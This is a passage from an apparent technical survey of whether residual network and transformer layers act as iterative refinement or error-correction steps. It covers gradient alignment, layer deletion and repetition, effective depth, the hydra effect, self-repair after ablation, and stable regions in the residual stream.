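*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) states the iterative inference hypothesis without mentioning gradients. Its version requires only that each layer act to reduce the error in the current guess. An update in any direction with a downhill component can do this, so following the gradient is a much narrower requirement.

Gradient boosting builds a predictor piece by piece, fitting each new piece to reduce the remaining error. *Functional Gradient Boosting based on Residual Network Perception* (2018) grows a residual network this way, using gradients with respect to the features, so the blocks approximate gradient steps by construction. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) describes two strategies for growing such networks. One chooses each block to minimize the loss directly, and the other fits each block to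 the negative gradient. The earlier work that introduced both strategies mentions in passing that the gradient strategy performed worse.

The gradient of the hidden state can be a poor guide for another reason. In a language model, the unembedding compresses a gradient over tens of thousands of possible tokens into the far fewer dimensions of the hidden state. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) compared moving the hidden states along their gradient with moving the logits along theirs, with the same limit on the size of the change in the logits. In every family of models tested, the hidden-state step was orders of magnitude less efficient at lowering the loss, so a block whose update has a cosine near −1 with the hidden-state gradient is not necessarily better.

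The evidence so far suggests that updates tend to lower the loss, though this follows partly from the network working at all. It doesn't support the stronger claim, in Jastrzębski and colleagues' conclusion, that residual blocks implement gradient descent on the activations. Gradient descent specifies a step at any state, but the cosines were measured only for the steps taken on ordinary inputs. Whether an update rule is the gradient of any fixed energy is a further mathematical question.

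### Borderline images and twenty extra steps

If later blocks make small improvements, they should mostly change the predictions for images that are nearly right or nearly wrong. Jastrzębski and colleagues called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip its prediction to or from the correct class, and followed such images through the last five blocks of ResNet-110. Overall accuracy and loss stayed similar across those blocks, but the next block corrected a sizeable share of the borderline images. Some flips are inevitable because the definition selects images that a small change can flip, so the improved accuracy on these images is more informative than the flips themselves.

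That improvement came with a higher loss on images that the network already classified correctly. Training loss fell steadily across the five blocks, but test loss rose after the last one, even though that block's average cosine was negative.

These two facts are compatible because an average cosine counts every image equally, while the loss depends heavily on a few confident mistakes, which have the largest gradients. Suppose the inner product of update and gradient is −0.01 for each of 95 images and +0.5 for each of 5 confidently misclassified images. The average cosine could easily be negative, yet the total loss would rise by about 1.55.

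When the last block was repeated for 20 extra steps, the cosine between its output and the loss gradient stayed negative throughout if the output was scaled down, but only for the first two steps if it wasn't. With scaling, averaged over four runs, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53% and training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but test loss rose.

The gain of ten percentage points is small, since there were about 51 borderline test images on average and ten percent of those is about five images out of a test set of 10,000. The scaled steps also keep the state close to where it was, so the block's output may barely change between repetitions, and twenty such steps may amount to one longer step in a direction that already lowered the loss.

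Simply making the network more confident in whatever it already predicts would produce the same pattern in the losses. On the training set nearly every prediction is right, so extra confidence lowers the loss. On the test set, ResNet-110 gets about 6% of images wrong, and extra confidence can sharply raise the loss on those images. If the probability of the right class falls from 1% to 0.1%, that image's loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. Entropy did fall across the last five blocks in every group of images, which fits this explanation. But added confidence alone never changes the top class, so the last block must also do something more specific to correct the borderline images.

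### Sharing one block across many steps

If the later blocks all perform the same kind of refinement, they should be able to share weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore made all blocks from the fifth onward in each stage of ResNet-110 share weights, which cut the number of parameters to about a third.

The network with shared weights did worse than the ordinary ResNet-110 on the training set. On validation images it was also clearly worse than ResNet-38, an unshared network with about as many parameters and similar training accuracy. Repeating one operation made the activations and gradients explode at the start of training. The poor performance contradicts Liao and Poggio's more favourable results with shared weights, which Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute to a comparison with shallower networks.

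They fixed this by changing the batch normalization. They started its scale parameter at 0.1 to keep early updates small. They also gave every step its own normalization statistics, scale and offset, but still shared the convolution weights across steps. All the changes helped, and separate statistics helped most. The test errors below each come from four runs.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
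|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38, unshared | 0.57 million | 6.99% | 29.66% |
| ResNet-110, shared and repaired | 0.57 million | 6.62% | 29.94% |
| ResNet-146, shared and repaired | 0.58 million | 6.82% | 29.49% |
| ResNet-182, shared and repaired | 0.58 million | 6.97% | 29.33% |
| ResNet-110, unshared | 1.74 million | 6.13% | 27.54% |

On CIFAR-10, the repaired ResNet-110 beats the unshared network of the same size by about 0.4 percentage points, but adding more repetitions reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, more repetitions help slightly, but the unshared ResNet-110 is still about two points ahead of all the shared versions. Sharing weights is therefore possible, but distinct weights still have some benefit.

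Even the repaired networks don't apply exactly the same function at each step, because the normalization differs. The cosine also followed a similar trend in the shared and unshared networks, so we can't use gradient alignment to determine whether successive blocks repeat one operation.

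## Do successive layers repeat one operation or do different jobs?

ResNet-110 still worked when its later blocks shared weights, but it lost some accuracy, so neighbouring blocks may do similar but not identical work. Greff and colleagues had already proposed that all the blocks in a stage, meaning a run of blocks between two changes in the size of the state, estimate the same features. On their view, the network moves to a more abstract description only between stages, so if the first block of a stage detects simple shapes, the later blocks detect the same shapes more accurately.

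### Refining the same features

Take one feature in a stage, let a(k) be its value after block k, and let A be the value it is heading towards. Both depend on the input image. Greff and colleagues require every a(k) to be right on average across images:

E[a(k) − A] = 0

Subtracting one block's version of this equation from the next block's gives E[F] = 0, so each block's update F must average zero. They checked this condition on 5,000 validation images in a 50-layer residual network with four stages. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its standard deviation shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks underestimated the final values.

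These results could look much the same without refinement. Suppose the blocks in a stage added unrelated random updates, each with mean zero and variance v, and take the stage's final output as A. The error would have variance 3v with three blocks left, 2v with two, and v with one. The spread would shrink because fewer updates remain, and the average error would be zero throughout. Greff and colleagues note that batch normalization also makes a zero-mean update likely.

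Chu, Yang and Tadinada provide more specific evidence in pictures, reproduced by Greff and colleagues, that follow one filter through the three blocks of a network's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The filter became more selective but still responded to the same kind of feature.

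### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted one block at a time from a trained 110-layer residual network, which has 54 blocks, and let the state pass through unchanged. Only deleting the blocks that change the state's size made a noticeable difference. This suggests that most blocks don't build a new description from the previous one, since deleting such a block should ruin everything after it. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

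Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly, from about 6% for the full network to around 20% with 10 blocks gone. Swapping random pairs of blocks of the same size also raised the error smoothly as the amount of shuffling increased.

Veit and colleagues explain this by treating the network as an ensemble, a collection of models whose outputs are combined. A signal can go through each block or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths from input to output. Deleting one block removes half of the paths, but an ensemble can lose many members without failing. They also estimated that almost all of the training gradient flows through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the paths. To check this, they trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% error with ordinary training.

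The paths are not really separate voters, though. With three blocks, the output is

y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The output of three residual blocks is a sum of four terms, the input and each block's output, and it splits into eight independent paths only if the blocks are linear. Greff and colleagues offer another explanation of why removing a block does little harm. They argue that the next block receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still do most of its job.

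Some evidence suggests that the blocks don't need each other's output much. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten residual functions side by side in each block. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 6.42%, while two 110-layer networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 6.37% and 6.61%. An 8-layer network with 23 functions side by side did worse, at 7.37%, so some sequential computation still helped.

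Deleting or swapping layers can't show whether they repeat one operation. The constant-adding network from the square-root example gives the same answer with its layers in any order, and so does a network that repeats Newton's method, because its layers are identical. Repeating a layer is a better test, because extra steps of Newton's method leave the state at √2, while extra steps in the constant-adding network keep changing it.

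### Skipping, swapping and repeating transformer layers

Belrose and colleagues repeated the deletion test in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted individual layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, probably because it works as an extension of the embedding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that some of the layers' operations commute.

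Lad and colleagues based the four stages of inference mentioned earlier on measurements of what layers do at different depths. Attention heads in early layers attend more to the previous five tokens, which is consistent with joining word fragments. Through the first half of the network, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final output. Around the midpoint, "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, appear, and the decoded output starts to approach the final one. These neurons are most common at about 85% of the network's depth. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons.

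Lad and colleagues classify neurons by their output weights and find that the mixture of types differs between layers. This is fairly direct evidence against one repeated operation, because layers that shared the same weights would all contain the same mixture. However, the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and averages over many tokens can hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

Repeating layers in language models gives a similar result. Balef and colleagues summarise experiments from *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2025), in which the models' middle layers had similar states. Removing some of these layers did not cause catastrophic failure, but repeating a single layer severely degraded performance. The middle layers therefore share a format without being copies of one another.

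In Balef and colleagues' experiments, repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the six tabular models, as we would expect if those layers perform a refinement step that can usefully run again. But the tabular models were more sensitive to layer swaps than language models are. This may be because their layers depend on a particular order, although a swap also disturbs two layers at once, which makes it harder to recover from.

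### The change around mid-depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the later layers contribute in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They note that earlier studies found models generally robust to skipping and swapping layers, except on mathematical tasks, so they worked mainly with grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B, and most results come from 10 problems.

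The first measurement was the size of each layer's update relative to the state. This ratio dropped abruptly around the middle of the network, stayed lower through most of the second half, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is normal because the state grows as updates accumulate, but that growth alone would make the decline gradual.

They then measured the cosine between each update and the state. A negative cosine suggests that the layer erases something already in the state, and a positive cosine suggests that the layer strengthens it. After a short positive phase, most layers in the first half had negative cosines. The cosines then abruptly became positive at about the depth where the updates became smaller. The measure is crude because a layer that adds something new while erasing something else would show only the erasure.

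The most informative test was an intervention. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer, let the rest of the network run, and compared every later layer's update with its update in the normal run:

change in layer l = ‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the normal update and ū(l) is the update after the skip. The reported value is the largest over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer used only occasionally would still register. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, even though it affected the model's output about as strongly.

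By the same measure, skipping the second layer of the Newton square-root network changes the third layer's update from −0.00245 to −0.0833, a relative change of about 33. In the constant-adding network the change is zero. The late layers of Llama look more like the constant-adding network on this measure. Csordás and colleagues say that these layers refine the output distribution, and logit lens results support this, since the decoded prediction starts approaching the final one at the same depth. But this is refinement only in the sense that the readable estimate improves, since these layers mostly don't respond to changes in one another's updates.

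They also skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on them. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer's output can reach later tokens only through the attention layers after it, but the effect drops surprisingly early.

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences. They studied 26 models from seven families, including some trained to fill in masked tokens rather than predict the next one. In the ESM2 family, the weak effect of late layers was visible at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, skipping many layers in the second half barely changed later computation.

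Two model families differed. In ESM3, which also takes protein structure as input, the weakest effects were mainly in the early layers. In ProGen3, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, the pattern didn't strengthen with size. So a transformer's layers don't necessarily divide at the middle.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, each step needs the output of an earlier layer, so longer problems should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. If e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens, the score is

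d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

the average layer number weighted by importance. With importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in a three-layer network, d is 1.5. If the importances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it rises to 2.3.

The score, d, didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question, in tests with 20 examples at each level. The score would miss some kinds of extra work, though. If a harder problem doubled the importance of all three layers, d would still be 1.5. The scored answers can also run over many tokens, and a written solution can spread its difficulty across them, so that no single token needs much depth.

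Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. They defined "effective depth" in three ways: the layer where the cosine between update and state turns positive, the layer where the decoded output's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the top five tokens of the two outputs first overlap by more than 0.3. The table gives each as a fraction of total depth, first for everyday text completion (HellaSwag) and then for difficult school competition problems (AIME).

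| Base model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth is a fairly stable share of total depth and doesn't adapt to difficulty. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning didn't use a larger share either. But for the 14B model on everyday text, the useful part of the network ends at 58%, 85% or 96% of total depth, depending on the definition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their decoding-based measures are somewhat unstable.

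*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* challenges the conclusion with a more controlled task. Each prompt is a short family story that ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model must give the relationship as a single token, so it can't write out intermediate steps. The number of family links in the chain, from 2 to 10, sets the difficulty.

In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of all lengths, but these models did poorly throughout. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two 7B Qwen models, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for easier stories than for harder ones. To trace where information moved, the study changed one relationship in a story and copied single hidden states from the original run into the altered one. The models generally began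 passing information between tokens at earlier layers when the stories were longer.

The clearest adaptation appeared after full fine-tuning on the task, when GPT-2 and Pythia models reached the right answer later in the network for longer stories. They also lost general language ability and did worse on stories longer than any in training. A lighter method that adjusted only the attention layers avoided both problems, but the layer at which the answer appeared no longer depended on story length. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, while fine-tuning a Llama model made little difference.

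These results conflict less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues mainly locate a change in the network's overall behaviour, averaged over many tokens, while the family stories show when a particular answer becomes readable. A network could switch from building features to forming predictions at a fixed depth and still need a few more layers to reach a difficult answer.

### Do the late layers compute anything new?

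Csordás and colleagues also trained a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's state. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model had finished the smaller model's computation early and then done something new, the smaller model's last layers would have best matched the larger model's middle layers.

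Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. Their experiment rules out extra stages added at the end, at least for this pair of models. It is weaker evidence that the larger model computes nothing new, because a new result could occupy only a few directions in the state and barely affect the average prediction error. Across 132 open base models, however, deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after the team controlled for width.

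Other evidence suggests that late layers sometimes do more than make small refinements. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seemed to work independently, and the model combined information from earlier tokens only from about layer 40 onward, largely through one layer. Leela's last three layers accounted for most of its gain in playing strength. In the tabular models, classifiers trained on one layer's states transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones, so later layers seem to keep existing features and add new ones.

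Overall, the evidence fits stages that do different jobs, with layers inside each stage doing partly overlapping work. How much of that work is repetition may depend on the task and on training. On small tabular prediction problems, Balef and colleagues found that one layer applied repeatedly matched six distinct layers and clearly beat a single layer applied once, so the extra steps mattered more there than having different weights. No comparable result shows that one repeated layer could replace the middle layers of a large language model, and the repetition experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that it can't without retraining.

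## Does the forward pass recover when part of it is removed or disturbed?

Layers that do different jobs could still correct one another's errors. If they do, later layers should add more to the running state when an earlier layer adds less, and the state should return to its usual path after it is disturbed. Researchers test the first prediction by removing parts of a trained network and the second by changing the state directly.

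### Direct and total effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a forward pass without changing the weights. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated prompt (resample ablation).

Ablating a component changes the output in two ways. The component stops writing its vector into the residual stream, and every later component reads a different state and may compute a different update. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. If we hold the scale factor in the final normalization fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from all the layers. A component's direct effect on a token's logit is its own term in that sum. The total effect of ablating it is the change in that logit when everything downstream recomputes.

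Suppose a component adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing downstream reacts, ablating it lowers the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as this difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3,

where ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. The definition covers only contributions to the output. If later layers used the component's output as an input, self-repair doesn't tell us whether they found that input elsewhere.

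### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn and measured the logit of the model's top token.

For most prompts and layers, an ablation did less harm than the layer's direct effect would suggest. They had expected at least as much harm, since an ablation also disrupts the input to later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than it had in the intact network, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

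Late MLP layers responded differently. In the intact network, many of them lower the logit of the top token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less when an attention layer was ablated. After ablations at the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their relative sizes changed with depth, and after ablations at layer 23 almost all of the response came from reduced erasure.

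The effect doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend on any one of them. The Chinchilla model showed the effect even though it was trained without any form of dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components and so reward robustness.

Their toy model shows why a small total effect is ambiguous. A component x normally outputs a signal u, and a later component f can see both:

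y = x + f(x, u).

If y = x + f(x), at least two kinds of function f leave y unchanged when we set x to 0. One is erasure, where f(x) = −x and y is always zero. Another is self-repair, where f(x) is 0 if x = u and is u otherwise, so y = u whether x is u or 0. Ablating x has zero total effect under both, but the signal u reaches the output only under self-repair.

A third function, f = u − x, also passes the test and computes its update from the remaining error. The three functions give different results when we weaken x without removing it.

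| Value of x | y with erasure | y with the self-repair switch | y with f = u − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | u | u |
| 0.5u | 0 | 1.5u | u |
| 0 | 0 | u | u |

The switch overshoots because it supplies the whole signal whenever x is not exactly right. Only f = u − x, which supplies the difference between u and x, corrects disturbances of every size. Newton's method for √2 does the same for starting points near the root. Deleting a component can't show whether a network uses f = u − x or the switch.

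Partial erasure causes a further problem. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that contributes x and a later one that contributes −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Ablating the first component lowers the output by 0.3x, so the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair, even though the pair's whole net contribution is gone and nothing has been repaired in the ordinary sense.

### What makes up for the loss?

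Both kinds of response had already appeared in GPT-2 Small, on a task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, others, which they named backup name movers, took over.

McDougall and colleagues traced part of the compensation to copy suppression. A copy-suppression head attends back to an earlier appearance of the token that the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. If we ablate the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the copy-suppression head lowers the "Mary" logit by less, and the logit partly recovers.

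In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how much each mechanism contributes on the same kind of sentence. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that did most to retrieve the name. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits of the margin between the right name and the wrong one. Of this, 0.51 came from other heads and MLP layers contributing more, 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, and the remaining 0.14 or so from the final normalization.

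The normalization can matter much more on ordinary text. It divides the state by a scale factor S proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, with no compensation from later components. It multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change which token ranks first.

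Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, mostly on a million tokens of ordinary text, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. A few neurons in the last MLP layer accounted for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons compensated by erasing less, as the late MLP layers did in Chinchilla, and the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

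Repair was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. The correct token's logit sometimes rose after ablation. For some heads with a large direct effect, that effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablating them. A process that measured and removed its remaining error should repair more regularly.

Rushing and Nanda nevertheless see some support for iterative inference. They suggest that an early component writes a signal that a task needs doing, the first head that can do it does so, and that head's output marks the task as done. If we remove that head, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Backup name movers move names on some ordinary text, and they start doing so when given the state that the name movers normally read. Adding one GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its own input made the head contribute less, as if the task were already done.

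This account requires redundancy, with several heads able to do the same job. Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the repair of one attention head grew as a model was fine-tuned on the name task.

### A weaker signal instead of a missing one

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is mostly the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. They tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the margin between the two answers. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, from normal (a dose of 1) through the midpoint between their values for the true and false versions of the statement (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). At each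 dose, they measured how much 81 later directions, such as individual neurons, contributed to the right answer.

For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those moved against the disturbed neurons. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted fairly well the contributions at two doses in between. If a backup switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 Small's name task followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the signal in the intact model.

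The straight lines are evidence against the switch but not against correction. In the toy model, f = u − x is also a straight line with a negative slope in x. It differs from erasure because f has its own source of information about u. There is some evidence for such a source here, since the lines fitted much better when true and false statements had separate intercepts. This means that some directions received information about the answer by routes other than the disturbed neurons.

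The experiment covers one task at one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. The proportion that oppose the signal may be quite different for other tasks, positions or directions.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Layers can also oppose each other in intact networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared the updates of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. If two such updates are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Updates of layers further apart were unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

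As a baseline, Patrawala and colleagues paired updates drawn independently from the layers' real outputs, which accounts for any directions that are common in those outputs. A typical case of opposition was still about three standard deviations from this baseline.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, possibly because they use dropout after each attention and MLP sublayer. GPT-2 still has gradually improving predictions and backup heads, so neither requires opposition between neighbours. Where the pattern occurs, training produces it. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, visible at 21%, and stronger after that.

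Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer's update causes the next layer to oppose it by adding α times that update to the next layer's input, with α between −1 and 1. The opposition grew almost linearly with α. At α = −1, which removes the update entirely, the next layer's update often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, most strongly in earlier layers. This resembles f = u − x more than erasure, because the next layer supplied some of what was missing. But removing the whole update creates states that don't occur in normal use.

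They also asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole update or only parts of it. They took the layer's Jacobian, a matrix giving the rate at which its update changes with each number in its input, and averaged it with its transpose. Each eigenvector of the result is a direction, and the layer multiplies the size of a small disturbance along that direction by 1 + λ, where λ is the eigenvalue. The directions that made up most of the previous layer's update had eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of the update almost completely and amplifies others by about half. For pairs of layers without the opposition, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

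In the square-root example, the slope of Newton's update at √2 is exactly −1, so a small error vanishes to first order in one step. A layer that adds a constant has a slope of 0 and leaves the error unchanged. A transformer layer with eigenvalues near −1 thus acts locally like an error-correcting step, but only in some directions, and it may turn one disturbance into another instead of removing it. We also can't tell from the eigenvalue whether the cancelled content was wrong.

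Patrawala and colleagues interpret the pattern as "propose and reject", in which one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. In the number "1,808,202", a layer might mark the last group of digits as possibly belonging to hundreds, thousands or millions, and the next might delete the wrong options. The researchers didn't test this interpretation directly, but tokens that depend heavily on context, such as digits and line breaks, did show more opposition than words like "sustainability".

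The opposition might have two other causes. Normalization removes the state's length from each layer's input, so a layer might add too much and the next might remove the excess. But the opposition persists in models that normalize differently, which suggests that this isn't the whole cause. The layers might also overshoot and then reverse, as an iterative method does when its steps are too long. Newton's method for √2 does this when it starts at 0.1.

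### Pushing the state off its path

A basin of attraction would appear as a set of nearby states that all lead to the same result. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such sets in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's state after the first layer for two prompts, A for one and B for the other. They then replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A) and measured how far the state after the last layer moved.

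For unrelated prompts, the final state barely changed at first as α increased, then jumped at an intermediate value, and then barely changed again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. With random weights the change was close to linear, so the plateaus come from training. Janiak and colleagues also saw the pattern in several other model families but not in Gemma. Pairs of very similar prompts gave almost linear curves, which they take to mean that both states lie in the same region.

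This result is the closest thing to a basin of attraction in an ordinary transformer. Starting states within a certain range lead to nearly the same final state, and those beyond a boundary lead to a different one. But the experiment leaves the earlier tokens untouched, and later layers can read them. A disturbed last token might therefore recover because attention brings the same information in again, even if no layer detects an error.

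Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether the plateau is equally wide in every direction. Theories of networks that compute with more features than they have dimensions predict that it isn't, because the network has to suppress interference between features while preserving the features themselves. In six language models, the researchers rotated an early state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and found the angle at which the state near the end of the network began to change substantially. Some directions came from contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others were random.

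An exponent p summarizes the shape of the plateau. If only the overall size of a push matters, p is 2, and an equal mixture of two directions breaks the plateau at the same size as either one alone. A higher p means that the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of them. The contrast directions gave a p of about 2.3, and the random ones about 2. At 2.3, an equal mixture has to be about 5% larger than a pure direction to break the plateau. The difference is small, but it appeared in all six models.

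Another way to look for recovery is to follow the disturbance from layer to layer. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and compared the disturbed state with the normal one. Their cosine returned towards 1 over later layers, and the difference between them along the added vector decayed exponentially. The cosine alone is weak evidence, since it also rises when the state grows and the disturbance stays the same size. For example, if a state of length 10 receives a perpendicular disturbance of equal length, the cosine is 0.71. If the state then grows to length 100 and the disturbance doesn't change, the cosine is 0.995. The decay along the added vector is more convincing, because some layer must have written in the opposite direction, although the disturbance could have moved into other directions.

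*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) makes the most explicit claim about attractors. They projected the states of Llama 3.1 8B onto the two directions of greatest variation across layers and texts, moved the state to points on a grid in that plane, and ran the remaining layers. They report that trajectories correct themselves and that the lower layers have attractor-like dynamics.

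However, a plane shows only two dimensions of a state that has 4,096. Because the states came from all layers together, those two directions probably capture much of the movement that every input shares as it passes through the network. A return to that common path would not show that the state had recovered the answer for its own prompt. The method also discards everything in the original state outside the plane, so it tests a very large disturbance.

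These experiments show damping in some directions and a kind of finite basin around normal states. Redundant heads, rescaling and the routine removal of earlier output account for much of the repair after ablation, and none of them requires the network to have a target state that it returns to. To establish a basin in the stronger sense, experiments would have to show that, after disturbances of many sizes and directions, the whole state returns to what it would have been for that input.

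### Disturbances that persist

Early layers are the clearest exception, since deleting the first layer ruins most transformers. In Chinchilla, ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the loss of two basic kinds of attention head, those that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

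The size of a disturbance doesn't fully determine whether the network recovers from it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes Gurnee's finding about sparse autoencoders, which approximate a state as a sum of a few learned directions. Replacing an early state with its approximation changed the model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original state. Error correction ought to remove approximation errors, since they are small and unintended.

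Repair can also weaken as models grow. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models using ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution to the name task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it restored only about 0.12. If later layers repaired damage by improving whatever estimate they receive, the larger model, which also has more layers, should have recovered more.

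Their explanation is that the smaller models rely more on copy suppression. In the four smallest, the margin for the correct name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. The suppressing heads subtracted about 25% of the final margin in the model with 410 million parameters and about 5% in the one with 12 billion, so the largest model had much less suppression to release.

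## Can a forward pass of fixed length converge?

The recovery experiments tested whether a disturbed state returns to its usual path by the final layer. In dynamical systems theory, an infinite sequence of states converges to a limit if, for any tolerance, all states after some step stay within that tolerance of the limit. A forward pass ends after L layers, so it has no later states to check.

*Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that compute by converging. In a Hopfield network, a model of memory, each stored pattern is a minimum of an energy function. The state starts from a partial or noisy pattern and moves so that the energy never rises, and the state it approaches is the answer. The paper contrasts such systems with feedforward networks, which compute an explicit function from input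 to output.
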